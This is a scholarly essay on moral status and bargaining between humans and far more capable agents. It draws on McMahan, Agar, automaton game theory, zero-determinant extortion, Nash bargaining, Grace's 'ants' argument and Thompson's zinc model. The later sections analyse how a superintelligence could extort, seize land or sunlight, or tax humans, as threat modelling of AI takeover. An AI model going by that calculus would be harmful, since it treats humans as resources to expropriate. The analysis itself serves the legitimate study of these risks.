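The argument is weakest where it moves from differences among humans to differences of any size. Thomas Douglas distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement affects status, from weak thresholds, above which moderate improvements don't affect it but larger ones could. Agar compares a weak threshold to the placement test at a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary in ability without being moved up or down, but a student who improved enough would join the advanced class. If "moderate" covers the whole range of human differences, equality among humans fits a weak threshold as well as a strong one. Human equality therefore can't rule out a higher status, though this doesn't show that one exists.

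Buchanan could reply that accountability for reasons is a difference in kind. We should reason with a being that understands reasons rather than manipulate it, and we can hold it responsible for what it does. He doesn't see how having more of this capacity could matter as much morally. Critics answer that accountability also comes in degrees, since a well-trained dog is slightly accountable for not biting the family's friends. A being that never gave in to prejudice or weakness of will might see humans as we see the dog. Buchanan denies that even the most intelligent dogs are accountable for reasons at all. He may be right about dogs, but children acquire the capacity over several years, which makes it harder to believe that a being either has it or doesn't.

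*Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan 2009) makes the most detailed case for a higher status. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. He observes that hardly anyone thinks persons are absolutely inviolable, because most people would allow killing one innocent person to save enough others. Suppose everyone agreed that "enough" meant about a thousand. McMahan finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person could then be permissible to save 900 or 950 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

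These numbers don't have to reflect a difference in status. McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so each would lose more by dying. People on a sinking lifeboat could likewise justify throwing a dog overboard on the grounds that it has less to lose, while still counting its interests equally. Douglas points out that equal status would be little comfort to the weaker party. If enhanced beings had many more interests, and stronger ones, others might owe them far more than they owed ordinary humans.

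McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that simply increasing existing capacities would not create a higher status. But he thinks the increases might combine to produce a new capacity, much as self-consciousness emerged from capacities found in animals. His candidates include a form of free will that many philosophers think humans lack, and the ability to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing and that the relevant kind of free will may be incoherent. Also, a capacity that made someone a better moral agent might give them more responsibility without making their life count for more.

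McMahan also questions whether this position is consistent. If supra-persons have the same status as we do, and we have the same status as humans with severe cognitive disabilities, then a very large difference in psychological capacity doesn't affect status in either comparison. It is then hard to explain why a smaller difference should put humans above animals. McMahan finds the view that humans stand above all animals and below nobody "too congenial to be true". Douglas similarly argues that our not wanting to be outranked is no evidence that we aren't.

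Agar offers a different explanation of why nobody can describe a higher status. If the status depended on a cognitive capacity, he says, anyone who truly understood that capacity could exercise it at least clumsily, and so would already have the status. People without the capacity could not describe it, just as someone who cannot reproduce the key steps of Gödel's incompleteness proof doesn't truly understand the proof. But understanding what an ability is often takes much less than having it. A person with no sense of pitch can explain what perfect pitch is and test whether someone has it. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, suggests that superhuman minds might have a property that raises their standing above ours and that we can no more imagine than a sea turtle can imagine our capacities. That possibility is no reason to believe that any particular agent has such a property.

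Giving other beings a higher moral status would not have to lower the status of humans much. By McMahan's illustrative figures, killing one human would still be justified only if it saved hundreds of supra-persons, whereas people kill animals for a slightly better meal. Humans would fare much worse if the abler beings set a single threshold for moral status just below themselves, as humans have done with animals.

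### One principle, different duties

Even if no one ranks above a person, people of equal status can have different duties. Suppose two people are each selling a house with a cracked wall, and both are bound by the principle "Do not exploit another's ignorance". One is a surveyor who knows the crack means the house is sinking. The other thinks the plaster has dried out. Neither buyer knows what the crack means. The surveyor would exploit her buyer's ignorance if she kept quiet and charged the full price, but the other seller would not, because he is as ignorant as his buyer. The same principle requires more of the surveyor because she knows more.

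An agent that knew vastly more than humans would have the duties that come with knowing more than someone else in nearly all its dealings with them. Humans would have the same duties towards it on the rare occasions when they knew something it didn't.

The principle is too strict if it bans every use of superior knowledge. Someone who spends months studying a company may buy its shares from someone who hasn't, and most people see nothing wrong with that. The seller could have done the same research. A better version might forbid exploiting ignorance the other party could not reasonably remedy. Without referring to the capability gap, it would allow most trade between equals and become more demanding as the gap grew. Fiduciary law, which imposes special duties on people such as trustees, follows a similar idea.

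The same principle can also become harder to apply as the gap grows. Equals can usually tell persuasion from manipulation. An agent that could predict someone's response to any sentence could say only true things and still bring about whatever decision it wanted. It would give the person reasons, as Buchanan's account requires, but the person's own judgement would hardly affect the result.

A principle can apply to everyone in the same words and still fail to protect the weaker party, as "The more intelligent party may overrule the less intelligent" does. Kant's view protects the weaker party because it absolutely forbids using people merely as means, regardless of anyone's abilities. The duty to help others is more flexible, since it leaves room for judgement and can require more of those who can do more. A superintelligence might therefore owe humans a great deal of help that they could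 not give in return, but both would be forbidden to use the other merely as a means.

The range property similarly limits oversight rules. A doctor may not force treatment on a competent adult, even though the doctor knows far more about medicine and may choose better, because competence is a threshold that the patient has passed. If competence instead depended on how a person compared with the most capable agent, a superintelligence could treat every human as parents treat a small child.

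### Moral truths that humans cannot grasp

A far more intelligent agent might also discover that humans are wrong about morality. Agar thinks we should in principle treat its moral judgement as better than ours, if it is sincere. He compares this to accepting the word of better mathematicians that 0.999... equals 1, even though the claim still strikes him as absurd. He draws on Michael Smith's view that true moral claims are the ones people would accept if they were ideally rational and informed. A superintelligence would presumably be closer to that ideal than humans are, though it would not reach it.

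This possibility doesn't refute the claim that the same principles bind everyone. Rationalists would expect an abler mind to discover more about those principles, just as it would discover more mathematics. But it makes the claim less reassuring, because those principles may not be the ones humans now believe in.

The usual reply is that knowing a moral truth doesn't give an agent a motive to act on it. Hume argued that reason affects what people do in only two ways, by revealing that something they would want exists or by showing them how to get it. Neither gives an agent a concern that it lacked altogether. He added that rationalists would have to show that moral facts influence every well-disposed mind, however much minds differ in other ways. They could answer that a mind indifferent to its duties is not well disposed, which may be true by definition but doesn't protect anyone who has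 to deal with such a mind.

Unlike Hume, Kant thought that pure reason could move an agent to act. He held that a perfectly rational will would always follow the moral law, without experiencing it as a command. But rationality in this sense already includes acting morally. An agent could be far better than humans at predicting, planning and achieving its goals without being perfectly rational in Kant's sense. So one can accept Kant's account of what binds an agent without expecting a more intelligent agent to comply. A related claim in AI research, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

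In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reject a similar inference about humans. They argue for using biological means to make people more moral, and they answer the objection that making people more intelligent would be enough. They think cognitive enhancement creates acute problems of its own, because it is easier to harm people than to benefit them.

Even if a superintelligence's motives led it to ignore moral truths, it might still discover them. The possibility that it would ignore them gives humans a practical reason not to defer to its moral judgement, because they might be unable to tell whether it was sincere. A superintelligence that claimed a higher moral status for itself would have an interest in that conclusion, so the charge of self-serving bias would apply to it as well as to humans.

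The difficulty would partly remain even if a superintelligence sincerely cared about morality, because it might correctly conclude that humans should give up something they valued highly. Humans who refused would be relying on moral judgements they had good reason to think were worse than the superintelligence's. Agar would prefer to avoid this situation. He argues that even if beings of higher moral status are possible, it would be wrong to risk creating them, because their needs would take precedence over ours and nobody has an obligation to bring them into existence.

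## Repeated games between players of unequal complexity

The weaker party needs to know what it can secure for itself against an opponent who cares only about winning, whatever morality requires of the more capable party. In one round of matching pennies, a player can secure the value of the game by tossing a coin in private. But parties often deal with each other many times, and an opponent with a better memory may find patterns in a player's past moves. Game theorists have worked out how much better that memory has to be to do this. They model each player as a finite automaton, a strategy with a fixed number of memory states, and ask what happens as one player's number of states outgrows the other's.

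### How a finite automaton plays

A finite automaton has a set of states, including a starting state. One rule assigns a move to each state, and another determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's latest move. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) gives an example with two states. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this automaton would cooperate until the opponent defects, then defect forever.

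| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

With only two states, this player cannot tell an opponent who defected once from one who defected fifty times. More states let a player distinguish more histories and respond differently to them. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry out a strategy, which is one for each different way the strategy might continue from some point in the game.

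The number of states doesn't limit how far back a player can remember. Ben-Porath describes a strategy that punishes a defection in the first round forever, but forgives any later defection as soon as the opponent cooperates again. Three states are enough to follow this strategy, even though the player has to remember one fact about the first round for the whole game.

The number of states measures memory, which is only part of capability. Ben-Porath limits the complexity of a strategy but not the complexity of choosing it, so each player picks the best strategy that its automaton can carry out. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) gives the example of an employer who trains a salesperson to follow instructions. The instructions have to be simple, but the employer can think about the training for as long as she likes. The theory therefore assumes that both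 players plan perfectly, and leaves out differences in planning, which are a large part of what people mean when they call one party more intelligent.

### When extra memory gives no lasting advantage

Ben-Porath's two main theorems, published in 1993, are about zero-sum games repeated forever. The smaller player uses an automaton with *n* states, and the larger player uses one with *m* states. Each player picks its automaton before play begins, possibly at random, and does not randomize after that. The payoff for the whole game is the average payoff per round. This average always exists because the two automata have only *n* × *m* combinations of states, so play must eventually return to an earlier combination and repeat from there.

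According to one theorem, the average payoff under best play approaches the value of the stage game (the game played once) when *m* grows subexponentially in *n*, meaning that (ln *m*)/*n* goes to zero as *n* grows. Every polynomial meets this condition, so in the limit a player with *n*³ states has no advantage over a player with *n*.

The smaller player can use the strategy in the proof as a practical defence. In matching pennies, it tosses a fair coin *n* times in private, writes down the results, and plays that list over and over. This takes *n* states, one for each place on the list. During one pass through the list, the larger player's moves depend only on its state at the start and the moves it sees, so it has at most *m* ways to anticipate the list. The chance that any one of these wins much more than half the rounds is at most *e*^(−*Cn*), where *C* depends on how much more. The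 chance that at least one does is therefore at most *m* × *e*^(−*Cn*), which goes to zero if *m* is subexponential in *n*.

Suppose the smaller player has 200 states and the larger player has 200³, or 8 million. By a standard bound on coin tosses, the chance that a given way of playing wins three quarters of the rounds in a pass is less than 1 in 70 billion. The chance that any of 8 million ways of playing succeeds is therefore at most about 1 in 9,000.

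Ben-Porath extends the result from counting states to a broad class of related complexity measures, and reports that Lehrer obtained similar results by limiting how many past rounds each player can recall.

### When the larger player can foresee every move

The other theorem shows that if *m* is large enough, the larger player can hold the smaller one to its pure maxmin, which is −1 per round in matching pennies.

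The simplest case is a smaller player with one state, which can only play heads forever or tails forever. The larger player wins when the pennies differ, so it starts with tails, which beats "always heads". If it loses the first round, it plays heads from then on. This strategy needs two states and loses at most one round. Choosing between heads and tails by a coin toss doesn't help the smaller player, because the larger player learns the result after one round.

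Against an opponent with *n* states, the larger player does the same with a longer list:

1. It lists every *n*-state automaton that the opponent might be using.
2. It assumes that the opponent is using the first one. An automaton's moves follow strictly from its rules, so this assumption predicts every move, and the larger player makes the best reply to each.
3. If a prediction fails, it goes to the next automaton on the list that fits all the moves so far, works out which state that automaton would now be in, and plays best replies from there.
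4. It repeats the third step whenever a prediction fails. The list is finite, so this can happen only a finite number of times.

The larger player may never find out which automaton it faces, but if no move ever contradicts its wrong assumption, its predictions are still all correct.

Early losses don't affect the payoff, because a finite number of rounds doesn't change the average over an infinite game. This seriously limits how well the theorem applies to real conflicts, where an early loss may be severe or final.

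The list of possible automata is also extremely long. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020), which studies matching pennies under another name, counts *n*^(2*n*+1) × 2ⁿ possible automata with *n* states. The larger player needs up to *n* states to keep track of each one, so against an opponent with 20 states, Ben-Porath's method could use about 5 × 10⁶⁰ states.

### How large the difference has to be

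Later work reduced the larger player's requirement to roughly 2ⁿ states. This makes sense if the smaller player is repeating a list of *n* coin tosses, because there are 2ⁿ possible lists and the larger player needs different states to remember which one it is facing.

Neyman showed that in matching pennies any exponential rate faster than 2ⁿ, such as 2.001ⁿ, is enough. In his proof, the larger player guesses a random sequence of *n* moves, replies to it, and tries another sequence if the guess fails. Each guess has at least about a 1 in *n* × 2ⁿ chance of leading into a cycle in which the larger player wins every round, so a player with enough states to make enough guesses will almost certainly succeed.

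Makarov gives tighter bounds for a stricter goal, which is to win all but finitely many rounds against every opponent with *n* states. This takes at least about 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ times some polynomial in *n* is enough. He shortens Ben-Porath's list by recording only what the opponent does after losing, which is all that a player who keeps winning needs to know. Opponents with *n* states have at most *n* × 2^(*n*+1) such patterns, far fewer than the number of *n*-state automata. But with this shorter list, the larger player doesn't know the opponent's current state when starting a new guess. Makarov therefore includes many copies of each pattern in random order, and proves that at least one order beats every opponent, without identifying which.

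For *n* = 20, 2ⁿ is about a million, while *n*³ is only 8,000. For *n* = 40, they are about 1.1 trillion and 64,000. The theorems describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, so they don't establish how well a player with 8,000 states would do against one with 20.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, asked whether the smaller player's payoff suddenly drops at 2ⁿ, and showed that it doesn't. A player with 1.999ⁿ states already holds the smaller player close to −1. The reason comes from information theory. A player with *m* states can store at most log₂ *m* bits, which is *R* = (log₂ *m*)/*n* bits for each move on a list of *n* coin tosses. If δ is the share of moves that the larger player gets wrong, then

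−δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − *R*.

For matching pennies, this gives the following upper limits on how often the larger player can win as *n* grows.

| Larger player's number of states | Largest share of rounds it can win |
|---|---|
| Any polynomial in *n* | 50% |
| 2^(*n*/10) | 68% |
| 2^(*n*/2) | 89% |
| 2^(9*n*/10) | 99% |
| 2ⁿ | 100% |

Against an opponent that only repeats a fixed list, the larger player can get as close to these limits as it likes. Neyman proved this for lists whose length the larger player knows, and *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata* (Peretz, 2013) extended the result to lists of unknown length. The outcome is less certain against an opponent that reacts to the larger player's moves. Neyman conjectured that the payoff still changes smoothly with *R*, except perhaps for one jump. Both the threshold view and the gradual view are therefore partly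 right about memory, because a subexponential difference gives no lasting advantage, but above that level the advantage seems to grow gradually.

The larger player also needs enough rounds to exploit its advantage. Neyman and Okada studied opponents with unlimited memory in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (2000). Neyman and Spencer report that such an opponent can hold a player with *n* states to its pure maxmin, the most that player can guarantee without randomizing, if the number of rounds grows faster than *n* log *n*. The opponent can't do this in a game of at most *n* rounds, because the smaller player has enough states to choose a random move for every round in advance and play them without repeating the sequence.

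*Growing Strategy Sets in Repeated Games*, by Neyman and Okada, shows that adding memory during the game does not protect a player if the memory grows too slowly. If the number of strategies available to the player grows subexponentially with the number of rounds, an unlimited opponent can still hold the player to its pure maxmin.

### Fresh coin tosses and other ways out

All these ways of beating the smaller player work only if it can't toss new coins during the game. If it can toss a coin privately before each round, it needs only one state to secure the value. The exponential threshold therefore measures how long a fixed supply of secret coin tosses will last, rather than how large a capability gap a player can withstand. Budinich and Fortnow found the same weakness in players with too few random bits.

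Neyman shows that a player with far more states than its opponent can secure roughly the value of the game with a single fixed list of moves. It could even publish the list in advance, because no opponent with so few states can exploit it.

Counting states can also make two players look more unequal than they are. Suppose one program repeats a list of a million coin tosses, and another records the million moves and then plays the winning reply to each. Both need about 125 kilobytes of storage, the first for its list and the second for the moves it records. But the list is part of the first program's rules, so that program has only the million states it uses to keep its place. The recorder has at least 2^1,000,000 states. Most people would say the two programs were about equally powerful, although the recorder is exponentially more complex by this measure.

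The theorems also assume that both players know the game and that neither can change it. An intelligent player's advantage often comes from finding a move that nobody else has considered, which these models don't allow. They probably underestimate what a more intelligent party could do in an open-ended conflict, though they overestimate what it could do to an opponent who can choose moves at random.

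### How limited memory can support cooperation

In games that are not zero-sum, the players can reach many equilibria, as long as each gets at least what it can guarantee itself. Ben-Porath shows that a subexponential difference in size does not change this range of outcomes in the limit. Neyman and Spencer find that with a large enough exponential difference, the smaller player's guarantee falls to its pure maxmin, while the larger player's rises to what it could get by foreseeing every move. The smaller player may then have to accept a lower payoff.

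In some games, a large difference in complexity leaves both players' guaranteed payoffs unchanged. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Either player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by always defecting, which requires an automaton with only one state. The opponent can't push that payoff below 1, even if it can predict every move.

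Limited memory can make cooperation possible. If two players with unlimited memory know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, standard theory predicts that they will defect throughout. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can gain future cooperation by cooperating in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that rational players can cooperate if the complexity of their strategies is limited, even if the limit is very high.

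The simplest case is a player who can't count to the end of the game. Suppose the smaller player has 50 states and uses the two-state strategy described earlier, while the larger player has no limit. The larger player's best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. The smaller player would gain by defecting one round earlier, but it can't count that far with 50 states. It could defect by round 50, but if the larger player then defected for the rest of the game, the smaller player would lose far more than it gained. So both cooperate for 99 rounds, with the larger player averaging 3.02 per round and the smaller one 2.97.

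If both players could count to 100, each would have a reason to defect before the other, and cooperation would unravel. The inequality helps both players in this example, though they could also get stuck in permanent defection. Neyman's later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a much more general result that requires only one player's memory to be subexponential in the number of rounds.

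In Hernández and Solan's model, players choose how much memory to buy. A player who never expects to punish anyone could save money by leaving out the memory states it would need for punishment, but then the other player could cheat without being punished. In equilibrium, each player therefore starts by carrying out its punishment, which proves that it has the necessary states. Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats before they get down to business.

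### Extortion with a one-round memory

A player doesn't need much memory to impose unequal terms. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a class of "zero-determinant" strategies that can fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs whatever the opponent does. A player using one remembers only the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on that round's outcome.

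In one of their examples, X's strategy makes her surplus three times her opponent Y's. A player's surplus is its payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection. The table shows how the strategy works, with the same payoffs as before. The third column gives X's surplus minus three times Y's. The last column gives X's chance of cooperating in the next round, with 1 subtracted if she cooperated in this one.

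| This round | X's and Y's payoffs | X's surplus − 3 × Y's surplus | X's chance of cooperating next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only X cooperates | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only Y cooperates | 5, 0 | +7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is always 1/26 of the number in the third column. Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The third column must then average zero too, so X's average surplus is exactly three times Y's. Press and Dyson derived this by setting a determinant to zero, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies. Ueda (2026) notes in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* that Akin later proved these strategies can control payoffs even if the opponent uses a longer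 history of the game.

Y does best against this strategy by always cooperating, which gives X about 3.73 per round and Y about 1.91. Press and Dyson expect Y to end up doing this if it merely adapts, adjusting its strategy to raise its own score without considering how X might respond. They haven't proved this for every case, but it happened in all their simulations. In each of ten runs where X demanded five times Y's surplus, Y adapted until X's score reached its maximum of 3.94 and Y's was 1.59.

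A longer memory doesn't help Y either. Press and Dyson prove that any long-memory strategy Y uses against X gives the same scores as some strategy that remembers only as much as X does. So the more complex player can be the one who gives in. X's advantage comes from committing to a strategy while Y adapts to it.

Y can do better by realising that X might change her strategy. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both worse off. Y can refuse by always defecting, which reduces both payoffs to 1. Y then loses only 0.91 per round while X loses 2.73, so X has good reason to offer better terms. But if X has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing gains Y nothing. Experiments could test whether people would refuse anyway.

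Extortion also works badly between extortioners. Two players who both use the strategy in the table end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after a round of mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that even a player who recognises others of its kind gains only a short-lived advantage, because opponents evolve to counteract the recognition. *The Art of War*, a study of strategies in populations, reports that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution but can be effective if a player can identify its opponents and treat them differently. A more intelligent player would presumably be better at telling which opponents merely adapt, and could extort those while cooperating with the rest.

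## Trade, bargaining and seizure between unequal parties

Extortion benefits the stronger party only if the weaker one keeps producing something to share. The stronger party often has other options, such as trading on ordinary terms, ignoring the weaker party, or taking its possessions and driving it away. Several writers have recently applied economic theories of trade and bargaining to humans and superintelligent systems. They disagree mainly about whether humans would have anything to sell and what would stop a superintelligence from taking it.

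### Gains from trade when one side is better at everything

In 1817, the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, which economists call the law of comparative advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, works through an example in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia is faster at making both.

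| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

When they trade, Freedonia makes extra buns and gives Sylvania 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania stops making buns. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

Both countries gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Both are therefore better off trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog than making everything at home.

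The size of the gap does not affect this result. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, the same range of prices would benefit both countries. But Freedonia would then save 3.6 seconds instead of an hour, which is probably less time than it would take to agree on the deal.

### Land, upkeep and substitutes

Ricardo's law compares trade with self-sufficiency, not with robbery. Suppose Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land, use the extra room to make its hot dogs and buns in 20 hours, and spend another 2 hours keeping the Sylvanians out. It would then work 22 hours, compared with 25 if it traded. Seizing the land takes less work than trading as long as holding it takes less than 5 hours.

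A large capability gap could make seizure more tempting. A Freedonia that worked a thousand times faster would have labour to spare and would be more likely to run short of land. It would also probably find it easier to hold any land it seized.

The law also assumes that workers survive whatever they earn. Suppose Freedonia can add machines that work as well as its own people and cost $1 an hour to run. A machine makes a hot dog in 36 minutes, so Freedonia will never pay more than 60 cents for one. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour. If her food and shelter cost $2 for each hour she works, she can't live on what Freedonia will pay. Switching to buns would earn her only 40 cents an hour. MIRI similarly points out that after cars arrived, the work a horse could still do was not always worth the hay it ate.

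So the peaceful outcome depends on the weaker party's property being secure and on the stronger party having no cheaper substitute for the weaker party's work. Secure property matters more. If Sylvania keeps its land, it can get by without trade by going back to working 50 hours. Without that security, Freedonia can force the Sylvanians to work for nothing, even if their skill is irreplaceable.

MIRI uses sunlight as its example of property at risk. Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that enclosed the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. Humans would also struggle to buy the sunlight, because they would have to use it to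 make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light.

The argument refutes the claim that humans would be safe just because the solar system is large. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would take the sunlight, since doing without it would be so small a loss that even slight concern for humans, or slight fear of them, would protect it. Yudkowsky accepts the point about concern, and says that whether Arnault *wants* to spend the $77 matters far more than how rich he is.

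### How a fixed bargaining rule can give the weaker party less

Comparative advantage leaves open how two parties will divide the gains from trade. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for this. If *x* and *y* are what the two parties receive, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their disagreement points, they should choose the outcome that makes

(*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂)

as large as possible, with neither party getting less than it would without a deal. Nash showed that only this rule satisfies a short list of conditions. One of them, symmetry, means that the parties receive the same amount if their positions in the bargain are the same. The rule therefore doesn't favour a party for being more intelligent.

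When the parties divide a fixed quantity that both value in proportion to its size, the rule gives each party its disagreement point plus half of what is left. The two farmers from the discussion of Gauthier can harvest 20 sacks of grain together. The table shows how the rule divides the sacks as the strong farmer gets better at working alone and the weak farmer loses the ability to.

| Strong farmer alone | Weak farmer alone | Gain from cooperating | Strong farmer's share | Weak farmer's share |
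|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 16 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The weak farmer's share falls from 6 sacks to nothing, although the rule stays the same and nobody cheats. If she needs 3 sacks to survive the winter, she already has too little in the third row, even though cooperation still produces a gain and she gets half of it.

Her share depends on how much she adds to what the strong farmer could harvest alone, so it need not fall as he improves. If the same improvement lets him harvest 16 sacks alone and the two of them 30 together, the gain from working together is 14 and she gets 7, more than she had at the start.

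Capability can also affect bargaining. Economists often use a version of Nash's rule that gives more weight to the more skilful bargainer. If the strong farmer's skill earned him three quarters of the gain instead of half, the first row would become 16 sacks for him and 4 for her. But a skilful bargainer can't take more than the gain from cooperating, as long as the weak farmer knows what she would have without a deal and is free to refuse one.

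### Why humans don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a superintelligence might trade with humans, a common answer is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) examines this answer in *We don't trade with ants*. People who give it usually seem to mean that ants have nothing humans want, and that if they did, humans could just take it.

Grace thinks this is wrong about ants. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops, carry glue into cracks or leave people's kitchens when asked. Humans can't force ants to do most of this work. They can only kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs.

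She also estimates whether the ants would be worth hiring. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so perhaps $5 a day would tempt them away from foraging. From how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that the colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Her figures are rough, but the ants could cost several times more and still be worth hiring.

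According to Grace, humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell ants what the job is or that they will get sugar for doing it. Humans and AI systems can communicate, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply. A superintelligence might have thoughts that no human could follow, but Grace points out that useful deals can be very simple, such as telling ants, "Go over there and we won't kill you".

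That deal would help the ants, but they would accept it only because the alternative is death. In Nash's terms, death is their disagreement point, the outcome they get if no deal is made. Being able to communicate lets the weaker party make a deal, but it doesn't improve that outcome.

Critics of Grace's argument point to animals that humans can communicate with. Dogs learn commands and understand rewards, yet people breed, confine and sell them rather than bargain with them. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, but forced them to work. Trade therefore requires both communication and a stronger party that is unable or unwilling to compel the weaker one.

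Ants' limited intelligence is also part of the obstacle to trading with them. An ant that could receive messages might still not understand "Clean the floor, but stay out of the kitchen", or remember an agreement the following week. Grace acknowledges that ants may lack the concepts, memory and stable identity needed to keep a commitment. Humans have all of these, but a superintelligence might find most of its work as hard to explain to a human as the kitchen rule is to explain to an ant.

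The strongest reply is that a superintelligence could replace human workers. Humans would want the ants' help because people can't build ant-sized robots that work as well. A superintelligence probably could build something that did a human's job for less than a human's upkeep. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans can do eventually, and that humans will then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to humans. She adds that this might happen long after AI becomes very powerful, and that humans would still have niche uses in the meantime.

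Human workers might also be too risky to employ because they could hold a grudge, which ants probably would not. If a job is worth $100 and there is a 1% chance that the worker will deliberately do $20,000 of damage, the expected damage is $200, so nobody should offer the job at any wage.

### Thompson's reasons for a superintelligence to hold back

A superintelligence that could take everything humans have might gain more by not doing so. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs human-owned zinc to make paperclips. Thompson starts with humans in a strong position, then removes their advantages in three steps.

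At the start, humans can still punish theft. They will do so if punishing it would harm them less than tolerating it, and the superintelligence will pay for its zinc because it expects this. If punishing would harm them more, the threat isn't credible and the superintelligence steals. So in Thompson's model humans may put up with small thefts, much as cities put up with some shoplifting.

**Rival superintelligences.** Next, the superintelligence becomes too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and humans can move to a rival's territory with much of their zinc production. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". If the local superintelligence takes everything, people leave and it collects less from then on. It may therefore take only part of the zinc, which Thompson calls skimming. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets each year after that,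 and *T* what it gets each year by skimming. If δ is the value it places on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now, it will skim as long as

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right side is the extra zinc it could seize this year, and the left side is the drop in later takings, discounted by a year. If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, it skims if δ is at least 0.5.

Thompson then considers a superintelligence with no rivals, so humans have nowhere else to go. He borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what it produces. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who stays does better to tax the villagers and leave them a reason to plant next year's crop. The superintelligence faces the same choice, and the same inequality determines which option is better.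 In this case, its takings fall after a full seizure because people who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate if people would then produce enough extra zinc to make up for what it gave up.

**Trade on credit.** In the last case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. It will take all the zinc humans stockpile, so they produce only what they need to live on and offer to make more if it pays in advance. Stealing their small supplies isn't worth the effort, so the superintelligence either ignores them or pays. It pays if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth more to it than ignoring them. Humans deliver because it would otherwise seize what little they have. Thompson adapts this case from Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

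Thompson concludes that humans face the worst outcome only if the superintelligence is impatient and they can neither punish it nor leave. But each case also relies on other assumptions, which the table lists.

| Case | What the superintelligence does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing costs humans less than the theft does |
| Rivals | Takes part of the zinc | Humans can leave with their productive capacity; some rival takes less; the rivals don't collude; the superintelligence is patient |
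| Single ruler | Taxes | Humans produce more if they keep some of it; the superintelligence is patient and can't do as well without them |
| Credit | Pays in advance | Humans can live on very little and all hold back production; the superintelligence can't force them to work, doesn't want their land and will wait for delivery |

The assumption that humans are hard to replace matters most in the case of the single ruler. If the superintelligence gets better at running the mines itself, *s* goes up. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 60, raising *s* from 20 to 50 raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.8. Once *s* reaches 60, no amount of patience makes taxing humans the better choice, because seizing everything brings in more in the first year and at least as much in every later year.

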